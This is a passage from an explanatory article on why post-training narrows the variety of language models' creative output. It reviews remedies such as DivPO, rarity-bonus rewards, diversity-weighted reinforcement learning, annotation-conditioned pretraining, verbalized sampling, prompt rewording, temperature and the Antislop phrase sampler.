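Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss but changed which pairs of answers go into it. A common method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, instead pairs the most unusual answer near the top with the most typical answer near the bottom. A setting called ρ controls how close to the top or bottom score an answer must be. If scores range from 3 to 8 and ρ is 10%, any answer that scores at least 7.5 can be the chosen one. DivPO would therefore choose a council story that scores 7.5 over a more typical heir story that scores 8.

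In their first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward didn't favor some names over others. The researchers generated 10,000 answers from each model and measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers.

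| Model | Average diversity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on newly generated answers | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO on newly generated answers | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the others, because a larger sample of valid answers contains more repeats. But the two trained models gave almost the same number of valid answers, and one model's answers were more than six times as diverse as the other's. Ordinary DPO evidently left this model with very few names, even though no judge preferred any of them, and a different rule for choosing pairs prevented this loss of variety.

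The results for fiction are more modest. The 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO reported in the paper's abstract comes from a task in which models listed five keywords for a story title. The researchers then had the original Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list. With ρ at 30%, these stories contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's keywords, though this count doesn't measure how much the plots varied. Their average quality score was 2.3% lower, as rated by ArmoRM, the reward model that had also helped to choose the keyword training pairs.

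### Rewards that leave room for more than one answer

GX-Chen and colleagues, who derived the tendency towards a single peak, also proposed a change to the reward. The developer sets a threshold for a good enough score. Among the outputs that reach it, the method finds the one most probable under the reference model, called *z*, and gives every good enough output *y* the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

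The second term is a bonus for being rare. In the formula for the best policy, it exactly cancels the reference model's preference:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *y*, so every good enough output becomes equally likely. At β = 0.1, a story that was one-ninth as likely as *z* needs a bonus of only 0.22. But the method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of plots. If 900 acceptable stories are about heirs and 100 are about councils, 90% of the output will still be about heirs.

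GX-Chen and colleagues report that the change improved both quality and diversity in language models. In their open-ended chat test, reward models judged quality. The test didn't focus on fiction, and the language models had lost little variety for the change to restore.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards differences in meaning directly. During reinforcement learning, a trained classifier estimates which answers in a group mean the same thing, and the method multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how different it is from the rest. In the earlier example, a judge scored the three lines about heirs at 8, 7 and 7, and the line about the council at 4. If the multiplier is the share of the other answers that differ in meaning, it is 1/3 for each heir line and 1 for the council line, so the rewards become 2.7, 2.3, 2.3 and 4.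 Training now favours the council line, even though the judge's scores haven't changed. The same calculation could also favour a bad story because it differs from the others in its group.

The researchers trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. At both sizes, their method gave more diversity than standard GRPO and better quality, as measured by win rates on two AI-judged benchmarks of general requests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

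These results suggest that the way training uses scores is partly responsible for the narrowing, since variety rose without a change of judge. They are weaker evidence that the stories became different in ways a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two features of stories that embeddings and word counts can miss, the emotional arc and the type of opening, and found that both still narrowed under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. If so, the judge's preferences still matter after the training objective has changed.

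### Keeping the range of subjects during fine-tuning

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for the loss of variety in SFT that doesn't use a judge's scores. It separates choosing what to write about from writing it. During pretraining, short labels precede each passage, giving details such as its topic, setting and characters. During SFT, the model learns to write an answer that fits the labels, but training doesn't adjust how it chooses them. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates labels and then writes from them.

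The researchers measured variety by having a Qwen3 model label eight features of each story, including its genre and location, and calculating the entropy of those labels. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary SFT 6.88 and the new method 8.30. The new method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. When the model wrote stories without first generating the labels, the score fell to 7.01. Much of the effect therefore came from choosing a subject before starting the story.

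In another experiment, which tests the cause more directly, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same size of model on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, training on stories about fewer topics produced narrower output, so example answers can narrow fiction without any preference training. The number of topics had much less effect on the labelled models.

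Quality is harder to assess because the Qwen3 model that judged it also wrote the labels. One sample story from the new method opens with a soaring crime rate and an alarming decline in the medical field. That is less usual than the moonlit cottage in the ordinary model's version, but not obviously better. Both models are small. The method also requires new pretraining, so a developer couldn't simply apply it to a finished assistant.

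*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses instruction tuning to teach a model to insert marked passages written more like a base model's output. Human annotators rated the trained model's output more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, with extra pretraining on varied creative writing, partly because later reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

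### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method, so it requires no training. Zhang and colleagues proposed it along with their account of typicality bias. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of just one joke. The application can then pick one of the five. The user can also ask for only low-probability answers, to get more unusual ones.

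The reasoning behind it is that different requests have different most likely answers. The most likely answer to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is a single joke, which a collapsed model will keep repeating. The most likely answer to a request for five jokes is a list, so even a model that always gives its most likely answer produces five jokes. If the model also assigns realistic probabilities to the jokes, the list can approximate the wider range the model learned in pretraining.

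Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request, measured with embeddings. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. Zhang and colleagues used a Claude model to judge quality. After DPO, Tülu 3 retained less than a quarter of the base model's diversity with a direct request and about two thirds with verbalized sampling.

Part of this gain does not depend on hidden probabilities. If a completely collapsed model returns the same five jokes every time and the application picks one at random, two users get the same joke 20% of the time, compared with 100% if the model is asked for a single joke. Asking for a list can therefore help even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate.

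### Why prompts seem to help metaphors more than stories

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling, which discards words that are much less probable than the most likely one, and found that answers were still very similar to one another. They concluded that developers would have to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially since they reanalyzed the human ratings from the original min-p study and found no gain in diversity. They tested prompts instead, trying five rewordings of a request for a metaphor across 12 topics and 15 models.

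The strongest rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. The researchers measured the result with effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of embeddings spreads across. The average rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for one model's answers and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. Longer answers don't explain the increase, because the rewording with the largest gain also produced the shortest ones.

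The number of ideas increased much less clearly. A language model sorted the answers by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the answers the model could sort, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the share it couldn't sort roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Those answers might contain new ideas or just obscure ones, and the researchers didn't test quality.

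Thennal D K and Hatzel made a more demanding request of models that took turns writing stories. Each model saw all its group's earlier stories and was told to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but models' stories remained much closer to one another than to people's.

The two results are compatible, partly because they come from different measures. Effective rank can rise when answers spread out in any direction, including in their wording. Thennal D K and Hatzel's judge had to choose which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third. Suppose stories by two models are 0.2 apart and a human story is 0.6 from both. If a prompt doubles the distance between the models' stories to 0.4, the judge should still choose the model's story over the human one every time. The test can therefore miss an increase in variety that leaves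 models' stories closer to each other than to human ones. The judge was also a small model that had agreed with people on 77% of ordinary triplets, and nobody checked it on deliberately unusual stories.

The task also matters, because a metaphor needs only one new image, while a different story needs a new situation, new events and a new ending. Two other studies suggest that prompts increase the variety of stories but don't fully restore it. Springer and colleagues asked Qwen and Llama assistants to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one conversation. Both approaches increased variety, but not to the base models' level. Chung and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier stories and asked for one with a very different plot and style, but its stories still varied less than those of any model they had trained.

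Changing the temperature helps even less. Temperature *T* raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so a higher setting flattens the distribution. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first only to about 96%. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested settings from 0.2 to 1.0 on three checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. After SFT, raising the temperature reduced how often the judge picked a story by the same model as the closer match from 99.2% to 76.9%. After DPO and reinforcement learning, temperature made little difference. They didn't test settings above 1.0, where variety might increase further but text tends to become incoherent.

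Raising the temperature would undo typicality bias exactly only if the model chose a whole joke in a single step. In the example of the three coffee jokes, the bias cubed their original probabilities, and a temperature of 3 would take the cube root. But real models apply temperature to every token, so a setting high enough to bring back a rare joke would also bring in wrong words halfway through it.

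### Removing stock phrases

Paech and colleagues' *Antislop* targets repeated phrases directly. If a listed phrase appears as the model writes, the sampler goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token, and lets the model continue. It can suppress more than 8,000 patterns while maintaining quality, whereas banning tokens made the output unusable at 2,000. Banning a token also removes it from harmless sentences, while the sampler lowers a token's probability only where it has started a listed phrase.

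They also built a training method that adjusts probabilities only at the token where an unwanted phrase would begin. It cut the listed phrases by 90% while maintaining or improving scores on mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. DPO removed fewer of the phrases and reduced both writing quality and the variety of words. Since both methods had the same goal, the difference in results is further evidence that the form of the update matters. DPO changes the probability of a whole answer, so it can affect much more than the phrase a developer wants to remove.

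These results concern wording. If the sampler blocks "his heart hammered against his ribs", the model can write that his pulse raced and leave the scene as it was. If the sampler blocks the name Elias, the model will probably give the lighthouse keeper another name. Blocking "lighthouse" might change the setting, but the plot could stay the same, with the heir coming home to an old mill with a secret. Russell and colleagues found that editing models' stories for style didn't make their narrative choices any harder to identify, so removing phrases probably leaves most plots intact. A direct test would compare the plots of stories written from the same prompts with and without the sampler.

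### Unlikely, but still there

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. If a reworded request produces a metaphor that the plain request almost never does, the model could already write that metaphor. The results of verbalized sampling and of Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings therefore suggest that training made many answers unlikely but left the model able to produce them.

The difference may not matter much to ordinary users. If a model writes a council story once in 1,000 requests, a user would have to ask nearly 700 times to have an even chance of seeing one. It matters more to developers, who can bring such answers back with a hidden instruction or by choosing from a list, without retraining the model.

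Prompting can't show that all the variety survived training. A model told to avoid clichés may work out something new rather than recover what the base model would have written. For stories, prompts have so far recovered only part of the base models' range. Training may have removed the rest, or made it so unlikely that no tested prompt produces it.

Prompting also can't show which stage of training made the answers unlikely. SFT on a narrow set of topics, DPO on an AI judge's choices, or reinforcement learning with rewards computed by a program could each produce a model that usually tells the story about Ines but tells the one about the council when asked for something else.
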